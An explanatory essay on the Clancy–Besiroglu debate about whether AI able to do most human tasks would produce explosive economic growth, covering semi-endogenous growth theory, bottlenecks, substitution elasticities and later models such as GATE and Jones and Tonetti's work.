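# The debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu on AI and explosive economic growth

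## The question, the two forecasts and the argument from growth theory

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that machines able to do most human work would make output grow much faster, and many economists doubt it. Clancy and Besiroglu debated the question in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023.

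Matt Clancy, an economist, was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wrote New Things Under the Sun, a running review of academic research on innovation. Tamay Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and associate director of Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu was the advocate in the debate and Clancy was the sceptic. Clancy told his newsletter readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that they wrote the exchange in a shared document over a few months. They also recorded a podcast in which each performs his own part.

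### What they were forecasting

Besiroglu began by defining explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average, sustained for at least a decade. Both forecasts assume that someone has built AI able to do most or all of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range, though he thought it very likely that growth would pick up somewhat.

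Clancy and Besiroglu left aside how likely such AI is, though Besiroglu mentioned a figure of about 80% for this century. Clancy gave no figure. Multiplying Besiroglu's two estimates gives a 52% chance (0.80 × 0.65) of AI followed by explosive growth, assuming the growth also arrives this century. This is consistent with a longer paper from the same year, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of both happening at about even. They also call any estimate below 20% for explosive growth given such AI unreasonably low, and nearly all of Clancy's range is below 20%.

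Asterisk's editors and the two debaters each described the supposed AI differently. The editors introduced the debate as being about AI that can do most of the cognitive work now reserved for humans. Besiroglu asked about AI that performs "most or all tasks", and his examples included running companies, carrying out experiments and directing films. In the newsletter, Clancy wrote about AI that can do any mental task a human worker can.

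Clancy and Besiroglu never settled on one wording of the condition, and the versions differ on physical work. A system that can draft contracts and design bridges but cannot lay a brick would meet the condition as the editors and the newsletter word it, but not as Besiroglu does, if one takes "all" literally. People would still have to do the building, nursing and repairs, and those tasks could hold back total output. Someone could therefore accept all of Besiroglu's economics and still give a low forecast by using the newsletter's wording.

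The word "tenfold" is similarly loose. Clancy and Besiroglu both used 20% a year as shorthand for explosive growth. Because growth compounds, ten years at 20% multiply output by 6.2 (1.2¹⁰). At 2% a year, the same rise takes 92 years. Clancy illustrated what ninety years of progress can do with the change from covered wagons to rocket ships.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start | Years to reach that multiple at 2% |
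|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 48 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 92 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 132 |
| 35% | 20.1 | 152 |

The 20% figure is ten times the growth rate of US output per person, which Clancy used as his base. Besiroglu spoke of gross world product, the world economy's total annual output. This has grown faster because it also reflects population growth and catch-up growth, the fast growth of poorer countries as they adopt technology already used elsewhere. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Clancy's employer, Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) puts recent world growth at about 3.5% a year. Ten times that is 35%, so 20% is a low bar by Besiroglu's definition.

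Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year of gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu kept that threshold but dropped the requirement that the growth last a decade. They count a single year in which gross world product exceeds its earlier peak by 30%, so their odds and the 65% in the debate refer to slightly different events. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, which already includes the chance that the AI never arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this estimate as conditional on the AI, which makes Davidson sound more sceptical than he was.

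### Why growth theory points to acceleration

Besiroglu's main argument comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which holds that growth comes from new ideas, that ideas get harder to find, and that long-run growth therefore depends on a growing number of people looking for them. The theory starts from an observation by the economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize, that any number of people can use an idea at the same time, while only one person can use a machine. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Every clinic needs its own supply of salts, but they can all use the same recipe at once.

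A firm that wants to double its output of computers can build a second factory with the same equipment and number of workers, and it does not have to invent the computer again. Doubling the capital and labour doubles the output. But an economy with twice the people and equipment also has twice the resources for research, and whatever the extra researchers find makes every factory more productive. Output therefore more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

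Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reduces the theory to two main equations, one for output and one for new ideas:

$$Y = A^{\sigma} L_Y \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$Y$ is total output and $A$ is the stock of ideas. $L_Y$ is the number of people making goods and $R$ is the number doing research; together they make up the population. The exponent $\sigma$ measures how strongly a larger stock of ideas raises output. On the right, $\dot A/A$ is the growth rate of the stock of ideas. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below one, twice as many researchers find less than twice as much. The exponent $\beta$, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, since a larger $A$ lowers the growth rate.

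For ideas to keep growing at a steady rate, $R^{\lambda}$ must grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$. If researchers are a fixed share of a population growing at rate $n$, this happens when ideas grow at $\lambda n/\beta$, and output per person then grows at $\sigma\lambda n/\beta$. If the population stays the same size, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero.

So the supply of people limits growth. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas and so raised output further. Davidson dates the end of that loop to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Even without that change, no human population can grow by more than a few per cent a year. Besiroglu thought this was why growth stayed near 2% in the twentieth century.

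Jones's numbers make that last step look too simple. US data suggest a $\beta$ of about 3 if $\lambda$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is also 1, each 1% of population growth supports only a third of a per cent of growth in output per person. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to longer schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of the world's people in research. None of these gains can continue for ever. If that is right, the steady 2% is a sum of temporary boosts. This counts against Besiroglu's explanation, but it also makes steady past growth a poorer guide to the future than Clancy took it to be.

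AI changes one thing in this picture. Nobody can manufacture people, but a firm can buy chips and run more AI workers on them. Labour becomes something that investment can increase, like machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the resulting economy with two equations that, in Jones's letters, look like this:

$$Y = A K^{b} \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} \propto I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$K$ is the stock of everything that people can make by investing output, from buildings to the chips that run AI workers. The exponent $b$ is the percentage by which output rises when $K$ rises by 1%. $I$ is the output spent on research, which replaces the number of researchers. $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The other letters are defined as before.

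If output rises by 1% and people invest the extra in the usual proportions, $K$ also rises by 1%, which raises output by $b$%. Research spending rises by 1% too, and in time that raises the stock of ideas, and with it output, by $\lambda/\beta$%. If $b$ and $\lambda/\beta$ add up to more than one, each round of reinvestment yields more than the last and growth accelerates. The factory example suggests that $b$ is about 1. For $\lambda/\beta$, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made for the US economy. The sum is 1.32, so growth would accelerate as long as $b$ stayed above 0.68. The 0.32 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu called the condition fairly weak for this reason.

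It is a condition for acceleration, though, and it leaves open how soon growth would reach 20% a year. To get a speed, Erdil and Besiroglu leave out new ideas altogether and ask how fast output grows if investment merely copies workers and machines. The answer depends on $s$, the share of output that people save and invest, and on $c$, the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job. With US figures for capital and employment, yearly growth comes to about

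$$g \approx 1262 \times s \times c^{-0.7}$$

They take $10^{15}$ operations a second as the computing power of a human brain, which makes $c$ about 15,000 dollars at the hardware prices of the time. A saving rate of 20%, typical of a Western country, then gives growth of 30% a year.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. At 150,000 dollars a worker, the same formula gives 6%. The calculation also leaves out depreciation. If chips lost a fifth of their value each year, the full version of the formula would give a result 14 percentage points lower. The 15,000 dollars covers only computing. An AI worker that lays bricks would also need a robot body, and Erdil and Besiroglu list the price of robots among their open questions.

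The wording of the condition matters here too, because the effect on growth depends on which work is automated. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of production and the automation of research separately. If machines can do production work, including building more machines, growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. If machines take over only research, the effect is much less certain. With $\lambda/\beta$ at a third, the long-run growth rate of ideas rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, far less than a tenfold increase.

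Trammell and Korinek do see ways for research alone to achieve more. If software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, so there could be a burst of fast growth before the long run. Past returns to research also look far higher in semiconductors and software than in the economy as a whole, perhaps high enough for explosive growth. Still, AI that does "anything mental" is closer to this uncertain case, while the strongest version of Besiroglu's argument requires machines that also do the physical work.

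### Two readings of history

Besiroglu argued that a forecast of 20% growth has some basis in history. Farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial societies grew much faster than farming ones, so growth has accelerated sharply at least twice. He pointed to the work of the economist Michael Kremer to explain how this happens.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the feedback loop between people and ideas on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and technology determines how many people the land can feed, then a population twice as large should grow twice as fast. This roughly holds for most of the record. In 10,000 BC the population was about 4 million and grew by less than 0.005% a year. In 1800 it was 900 million and grew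 by nearly 0.6%, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and grew by 2%. After that the growth rate levelled off and began to fall.

Kremer also compared five regions, including Eurasia, Australia and Tasmania, that had lost contact with one another about 10,000 years earlier. By 1500, their ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. The probability of that match occurring by chance is one in 120, which is suggestive, but five regions is a very small sample.

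Davidson found the ancient figures so uncertain that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BC and 1500. He noted that most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth acceleration, and a single jump gives less reason to expect another. A simple curve fitted to the whole record also sends gross world product to infinity by 2047, and models of this type imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. Like Besiroglu, Davidson explained this mismatch by saying that the old pattern held only while more output led to more people.

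Besiroglu's other precedent was East Asia, where China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea have all had periods of double-digit growth. These countries were adopting technology already developed elsewhere, and 10% is only half of 20%. The cases show that a society can build factories, train workers and reorganize itself at that pace for years, but they are not evidence that anyone can invent at that pace. Clancy accepted both kinds of precedent as reasons to give explosive growth some chance, but said that economists do not usually attribute any of these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence.

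Clancy put more weight on the last hundred years. Electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each transformed daily life, but US output per person kept growing by about 2% a year throughout. If AI is another transformative technology like these, the natural guess is that it will also leave the growth rate about the same.

Besiroglu answered that none of those inventions was a general substitute for workers, so none changed where the supply of workers and inventors comes from. Erdil and Besiroglu accept Clancy's inference for technologies in general, and would not expect even cheap fusion power to bring explosive growth. They treat labour as a special case because it is both the most important input to production and the one that investment cannot increase. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu added that 65% to 70% of the world's output goes to paying for labour. His reply is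 a good one for AI that fully replaces workers, but the comparison with electricity and computers is still largely persuasive for AI that replaces them only in some tasks.

Recent US growth figures do not show a break from the past. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second. These rates are for total output, so growth per person differs by the change in population. Quarterly rates also vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts rates of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the following quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. An annual rate of 4.3% means that output rose by about 1.1% within the quarter, compared with 4.7% at an annual rate of 20%. These figures do not test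 either forecast, since both concern AI that can do most or all of what people do.

Clancy did not dispute the theory's logic. He called Besiroglu's summary a fair account of the growth models, and in the newsletter he told readers that some "pretty mainstream models" imply the claim he was arguing against. He also granted that AI, unlike electricity, can produce ideas as minds do, which makes the loop from output to ideas and back possible, and this was one reason he did not rule out explosive growth. But he doubted that such models could be trusted so far outside past experience, and he questioned whether handing work to machines is new, since people had been doing it throughout the century of steady 2% growth.

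## What happens if AI automates most tasks but not all

Clancy and Besiroglu spent much of their exchange on what would happen if AI automated most tasks but not all. Clancy began with a model of invention by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In Clancy's version, inventing technology takes an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories and running experiments to working out how to manufacture and distribute the result. The economy grows by 2% a year only if every task gets done. Innovation also gets harder, so each task takes 1% more hours every year.

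Suppose machines take over half of the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do them stop working, nothing speeds up, because the other half takes as long as before. Clancy compared this to an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. If the displaced people retrain for the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many people and takes half the time. Automating half of all inventive work therefore only doubles the pace of invention, which would raise growth from 2% to 4%. By the same arithmetic, growth of 20% would require machines to do nine-tenths of the tasks, so that each remaining one had ten times as many people.

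Clancy thought automation had been much more gradual than this. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year, each remaining task gets 1% more people, but it also needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 2%. Clancy said this matched the steady growth of the twentieth century.

This balance lasts only if the 1% automated each year is a share of the tasks that people still do. At that rate, people still do 37% of the tasks after a century. If machines instead took over 1% of the original tasks each year, people would have only half of them left after fifty years, and automating another 1% would then free 2% of workers. Growth would rise to 2.4% after fifty years and 8% after ninety, and it would explode after a hundred, when no tasks were left.

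Clancy saw two ways to get explosive growth in this model. Machines could automate tasks much faster than 1% a year, or they could automate all of them, so that no step depended on a human.

### A growth rate and a level of output

Besiroglu agreed that bottlenecks make AI less valuable, but thought Clancy had made them too rigid. In Clancy's version, faster machines add nothing while people are still working on the other tasks. Besiroglu thought more machine work could partly make up for scarce human work. He guessed that if AI did 75% of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might achieve as much as doubling every human input. Digital workers run on chips, so he expected their number to grow at least tenfold. People would also concentrate on the remaining quarter of the tasks. He thought these effects together could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold, even if AI never did that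 last quarter.

Clancy was considering the automation of inventive tasks, which speeds up invention and so raises the growth rate. With three-quarters of these tasks automated, growth in his model quadruples to 8% and stays high until the rising difficulty of invention brings it back down. Besiroglu was considering the tasks involved in producing goods and services. Automating those raises the level of output, so growth is fast while output climbs to the new level and then slows again. With three-quarters of production automated, the effect on growth depends on the size of this single rise and how many years it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one-off rise a less robust argument for explosive growth than their other two, partly because it could be spread over a long period.

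### A worked example

Neither debater showed a calculation for the 75% case, but a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu makes one possible. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce task limits total output. The elasticity equals $1/(1-r)$, so $r$ is negative when the elasticity is between zero and one.

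Suppose machines do three-quarters of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone they displace moves to the remaining quarter. Output then rises by a factor of

$$0.25^{\,1/r-1}$$

Moving workers to the remaining tasks accounts for a factor of four, since each of those tasks gets four times as many people. The rest of the increase comes from the abundance of everything the machines produce. The table shows the total increase and the yearly growth needed to reach it in ten, twenty or a hundred years.

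| Elasticity | Rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 4 times | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 1/2 | 16 times | 32% | 15% | 3% |
| 2/3 | 64 times | 52% | 23% | 4% |

Besiroglu's tenfold to hundredfold range corresponds to elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu support such values with a review of US studies that found elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. Those studies measured how easily firms replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and equipment). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such estimates are too high for substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use them for new tasks as well as old ones, and the studies count both as substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average for capital and labour in a different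 review.

They also note that computers' share of the income earned in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

Even with an elasticity of 0.3, output in the example rises sevenfold, which is 22% a year if it happens within a decade. A low elasticity alone therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but a slow transition does, at least for the elasticities in the table, because none of them gives more than about 4% a year over a century. Besiroglu made the same point in the debate, saying that Clancy's argument required automation to take something like a hundred years.

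The example favours Besiroglu by assuming that machines are unlimited and that displaced workers find other work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. If the displaced workers stay idle, every figure for the rise in output falls by a factor of four. The sixteenfold rise becomes fourfold, and output does not rise if one task cannot substitute for another.

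### Would AI be faster than earlier automation?

Clancy thought history counted against a sudden rise in growth. Machines had already replaced many dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. Firms could in principle have built any number of these machines, and the displaced workers did move to other jobs, but the growth rate stayed the same. Besiroglu expected investors to concentrate on the tasks still holding back output, because automating them would be the most profitable. Clancy agreed that research responds to such incentives, but said they had been growing for a century. Wages had risen and firms were spending more on research, yet growth had not accelerated.

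Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast this earlier automation happened. They asked a ChatGPT research tool to list essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 72% of the tasks that people still did in 1950, close to Besiroglu's 75%. This took 73 years, at a rate of about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year.

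At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula in the worked example predicts that automation on this scale would make labour six times as productive, a rise of 2.5% a year, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's own figure of 2.3%. At an elasticity of 0.5, it predicts 3.5%, which is too fast. The record therefore fits Clancy's view that bottlenecks are severe and that steady automation keeps growth going without speeding it up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth (the growth that more labour and capital do not explain).

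All of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. The record also covers only one speed of automation, so it is not evidence of what much faster automation would do.

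Besiroglu gave two reasons to expect AI to automate tasks faster than earlier machines did. First, earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to make expensive changes around them. AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once with fewer changes. Second, earlier automation depended on engineers' ingenuity. For AI, compute (the computing power used to train and run it) can replace much of that ingenuity, and compute grows with investment.

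To support the second reason, he wrote that the compute used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown about 100-million-fold. This is a mistake, because twenty doublings in ten years give a factor of about one million ($2^{20}$). A 100-million-fold rise would need a doubling every four and a half months. Clancy repeated the larger number when he remarked that all this compute had not yet sped up economic growth. The mistake barely affects either argument, since a millionfold rise is still enormous.

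The amount of extra compute that full automation would need matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu say that the largest plausible gap in compute anyone has suggested, between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything, is a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings. They report that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and at that rate falling prices alone would take 83 years to close the gap. But algorithms also improve, and estimates they cite from computer vision suggest that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Together, the two trends would close the gap in 19 to 29 years, even if spending did not rise.

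This supports Besiroglu's forecast that enough compute to automate 90% of tasks would arrive no more than a few decades after enough to automate 20%. If firms automated those tasks over thirty years, machines would take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year, four times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured. That would be Clancy's first route, much faster automation. The weak point is the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves name general-purpose robotics as a plausible source of long delay.

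### Growth that arrives late

Besiroglu also argued that severe bottlenecks might delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, and could even make it more likely. While people still do a few slow tasks, much of the machines' capacity goes unused. When machines take over the last of those tasks, all that capacity suddenly becomes useful.

Erdil and Besiroglu simulated gradual automation by assuming that full automation eventually raises output a hundredfold and that machines take over tasks at a constant pace, for instance 1% of the original tasks each year. The lower the elasticity, the later the growth came. A simplified version assumes that machines produce a hundred times as much as people did on every task they take over, that displaced workers do not move to other tasks, and that the elasticity is one half. Output doubles in the first fifty years and reaches nine times its starting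 level after ninety. It then rises elevenfold in the last ten years, or 27% a year. With an elasticity of one-sixth, output is only 2.5 times its starting level after ninety-nine years, and the rest of the hundredfold rise comes in the final year.

This result depends on AI eventually automating every task. Clancy's steady growth requires machines to keep automating a constant share of the remaining tasks, so some always remain. Besiroglu thought AI would eventually automate them all. He saw no reason why there should always be something left for people to do once AI could do almost everything else, even with a million times more compute. If he is wrong and people permanently keep a few essential tasks, those tasks will continue to limit growth.

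### Models that work out the speed

In the calculations so far, the speed of automation is an assumption. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, where Besiroglu was associate director, derives it from investment. The first part of the model converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, which measures both the amount of hardware and the quality of the algorithms. The second uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates total output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model also includes the cost of expanding factories and data centres quickly, and users can add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase.

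Users also choose how easily AI and human work substitute for each other, how much compute full automation needs, and whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or all leave the workforce. In the worked example, that last choice changed the result by a factor of four. Any growth rate from *GATE* therefore depends on the user's view of the points Clancy and Besiroglu dispute. Epoch acknowledges that the model has a fixed set of tasks, leaves out the supply of data and does not distinguish manual from mental work.

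Jones and Tonetti instead base the speed on how fast machines have improved in the past. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In their slow case, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business as a whole. In their fast case, all machines improve as they have in the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points.

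In the slow case, income per person is only 13% above its old trend in 2060, and growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. For the first 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will ever do the last few per cent of tasks. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but if people must always do 3% of the tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5%, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In a middle version, where people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never gets there, growth climbs extremely slowly toward 19% a year. That long-run rate depends heavily on how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.95 for this, but at 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and at 1 growth would have no upper limit.

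In the fast case, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, but growth in the model passes 20% before that point. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed newer runs of this case in which growth reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. Their paper therefore supports Clancy on the next few decades if AI resembles earlier automation, and comes much closer to Besiroglu's view if AI makes all machinery improve as computers have.

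In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticised the January version of the paper, in which Jones and Tonetti put output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Coey's main complaint was that little in the model is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so researchers cannot concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model does not separately represent AI that helps to design better AI, or include digital workers as a kind of labour that investment can increase. Coey also doubted that numbers estimated from forty years or more of data would stay the same once AI changed how scientists work.

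The point about bottlenecks repeats Besiroglu's point about investors, and Clancy's answer applies here too. If researchers have always aimed at the most profitable bottlenecks, the historical figures already include the effect. The objection about missing feedback, in which AI helps build better AI, is harder to dismiss because data from before 2023 could hardly contain it. But nobody can tell from the criticism alone how much faster growth would be, and Coey admitted that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

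Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, says the newer runs reach 13% growth in 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then. The post attributes nearly all of this difference to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. Its author expects this around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies the 2040s or later. The post argues that once people no longer do any of the tasks that limit growth, it no longer matters how much human work used to hold back total output, and the remaining limits are things like energy.

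## Whether many small obstacles add up to a limit on growth

Clancy expected other limits besides energy to outlast the automation of mental work. Late in the exchange, when he and Besiroglu turned from models to practical details, he predicted that "a billion little bottlenecks" would keep slowing the automation of tasks by AI. His examples fall into seven kinds, and he suspected there were many more that only people inside each industry could see. Besiroglu replied at length on time and regulation and more briefly on raw materials, and he had touched on physical work earlier. He did not answer the points about training data, the demand for human involvement, or zero-sum contests.

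### Physical work, materials and data

Most tasks require someone to move or make something, and Clancy did not assume that robots would be able to do them. Besiroglu agreed that physical tasks might be hard for AI. He expected investors to focus on automating them, as they would with any other bottleneck, but this could still take decades.

Robots have improved since 2023. Carmakers are trying out humanoid robots in their factories, and researchers have used general-purpose language models to direct robots. This makes it less plausible that physical work will always need people, but it is still unclear what such robots will cost and how well they will work in less orderly places than a production line, such as a building site.

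Clancy gave rare earth metals as an example of a raw material that might limit growth. Besiroglu replied that a resource can seriously limit growth only if it is vital to the economy, if it has no substitute even with advanced technology, and if great effort cannot increase its supply about tenfold. He did not know whether rare earths met all three conditions, but he thought the argument was weak until someone showed that they did.

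Erdil and Besiroglu looked at energy and land in a similar way. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and people have built on only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. A decade of 20% annual growth multiplies output by 6.2, so neither would run out in that time, even if each unit of output needed as much energy and land as it does now.

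Besiroglu's test leaves out how long the expansion takes. A tenfold increase over ten years is 26% a year, but over thirty years it is only 8%. If output needed the material in fixed proportion, the economy could not grow faster than 8% a year during those thirty years, yet the test would not count the material as a bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered limits that nobody has identified yet. Growth has become roughly thirty times faster since the farming era and has run into one limit, the slow growth of population. From that record, a statistical rule for events with very few precedents gives a 40% chance that another limit appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settled on a much lower figure, mainly because the returns to labour and capital look high enough for growth to accelerate. Still, the 40% figure gives some support to Clancy's worry about obstacles he could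 not name.

Training data could be scarce because much of what workers know is not in a form that machines can read. Clancy said that even an AI with a robot body and willing teachers might have to learn a job as slowly as a human apprentice, because the data comes from doing the work. In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted this with chess, where a program can learn by playing itself very fast. He added that workers who saw jobs disappearing might refuse to share their data.

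Erdil and Besiroglu partly answer this by pointing out that developers can train a system once and then copy it. If an AI takes three years to learn plumbing, developers could then make a million copies that need no further training. The delay would apply once to each kind of job instead of once to each worker. It could still be long for jobs that differ from place to place or keep changing.

### Waiting for results

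Some processes take a fixed amount of time no matter how much intelligence is available. Clancy's examples were crops that have to grow and audiences with only so many hours a day for films and games. Researchers also have to wait for diseases to progress, social programmes to take effect, and engineers to build rockets, which sometimes explode.

Besiroglu proposed three ways to speed up research. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs almost at once instead of one a year. AI could design experiments that yield more information. Simulation could replace some experiments, for instance by predicting whether a drug is toxic or how a new chip will behave. He imagined a world that put a thousand times as much thought into research, a number he meant only as an illustration.

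Running tests in parallel can save time but takes more tests. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which of 1,024 pressure levels a part fails, and each test takes a year. The engineer could test the middle level, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and find the answer in ten years with ten tests. Testing every level at once would take one year and about a thousand tests. That is ten times faster but costs about a hundred times as much, which people in a much richer economy might gladly pay.

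Running trials in parallel does not make each one faster. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a thousand simultaneous trials will also take five years to detect them. For delays like this, Besiroglu's case depends on simulation, and nobody yet knows how many trials it could replace. He did not say how AI would get around the time crops take to grow or the limited hours in an audience's day.

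### Human involvement, rules and contests

People still go to concerts, plays and sports matches, even though they could stay home and watch the best performances ever recorded. Many prefer to be taught in person, and Clancy thought they might also insist that humans keep the final say in politics and the courts.

Besiroglu did not reply to this in the debate, but he and Erdil did in their paper. They guess that people would want humans to do 5% to 10% of current tasks. If other goods can partly replace what those tasks produce, as they assume, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. Even if people reserved 25% of tasks for humans and substitution were much harder, output would rise eightfold, about as much as in the earlier worked example with an elasticity of 0.3.

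The weak point in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is that their formula keeps tastes fixed as people get richer. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that people can stream Taylor Swift's songs whenever they like, yet pay a lot to see her in person. A richer society can afford more things of this kind. If automation takes a long time, people may by then want mostly things that machines cannot supply. Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if total output did not, which may be true, but the debaters' forecasts were about output.

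Clancy listed more examples of regulation than of any other obstacle. American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, drug companies must run clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He expected governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but slowly.

Besiroglu accepted that regulation might keep growth near its historical rate, but he was not confident that it would. He said the cost of training a given AI system falls about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Governments would then need surveillance on a scale that may have no precedent to enforce a ban. The possible gains would also give people strong reasons to remove or evade the rules.

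Besiroglu's last point was that workers would lose political influence if AI made most human labour nearly worthless. Rulers could use AI to suppress protests, and companies could put data centres far from cities, where sabotage is harder. The people who profit from AI might then write the rules. Besiroglu called this prospect very unfortunate and concluded that nobody could be confident about regulation either way.

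The argument from falling costs holds for bans on building AI, but most of Clancy's examples are rules about using it. Lower training costs would not exempt an AI system from medical licensing rules. Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example has the same limitation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers got machines, blueprints and skilled workers out of England despite laws against exporting them. Those laws were meant to keep technology from foreigners. A hospital or a building firm operates openly under its own government, so it cannot easily evade rules on using AI.

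Finally, some people use their intelligence mainly to defeat one another. Political parties compete for the same voters, advertisers for the same customers and companies for the same patents. If both sides buy better AI, they may both work harder and end up where they started. Neither debater estimated how much of the economy consists of such contests, so it is hard to know how much this matters for growth.

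### How the obstacles combine

Clancy replied that he had never expected any single obstacle to stop explosive growth. He argued that materials might hold back one sector, time another and regulation a third, and that the effects would add up.

The formula from the earlier example of partial automation shows how much this could matter. If one obstacle keeps people working on 10% of tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity, Jones and Tonetti's low value for how easily tasks replace one another implies that output rises 27-fold, equivalent to 39% a year over a decade. If five obstacles each protect a different 10% of tasks, output rises only 2.7-fold, or 10% a year. So even if each obstacle is harmless on its own, all five together may not be.

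Erdil and Besiroglu object that the obstacles are not independent. If seven obstacles each had an independent 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, the probability that at least one would block it would be 68%. But all seven may depend on how much a large supply of intelligence can achieve. An AI workforce able to find substitutes for rare metals could probably also design better drug trials. In that case, the combined probability could be much closer to 15%. This objection weakens any attempt to reach a low forecast by simply adding up risks. It is less effective against Clancy's point that obstacles too small to block growth separately could do so together.

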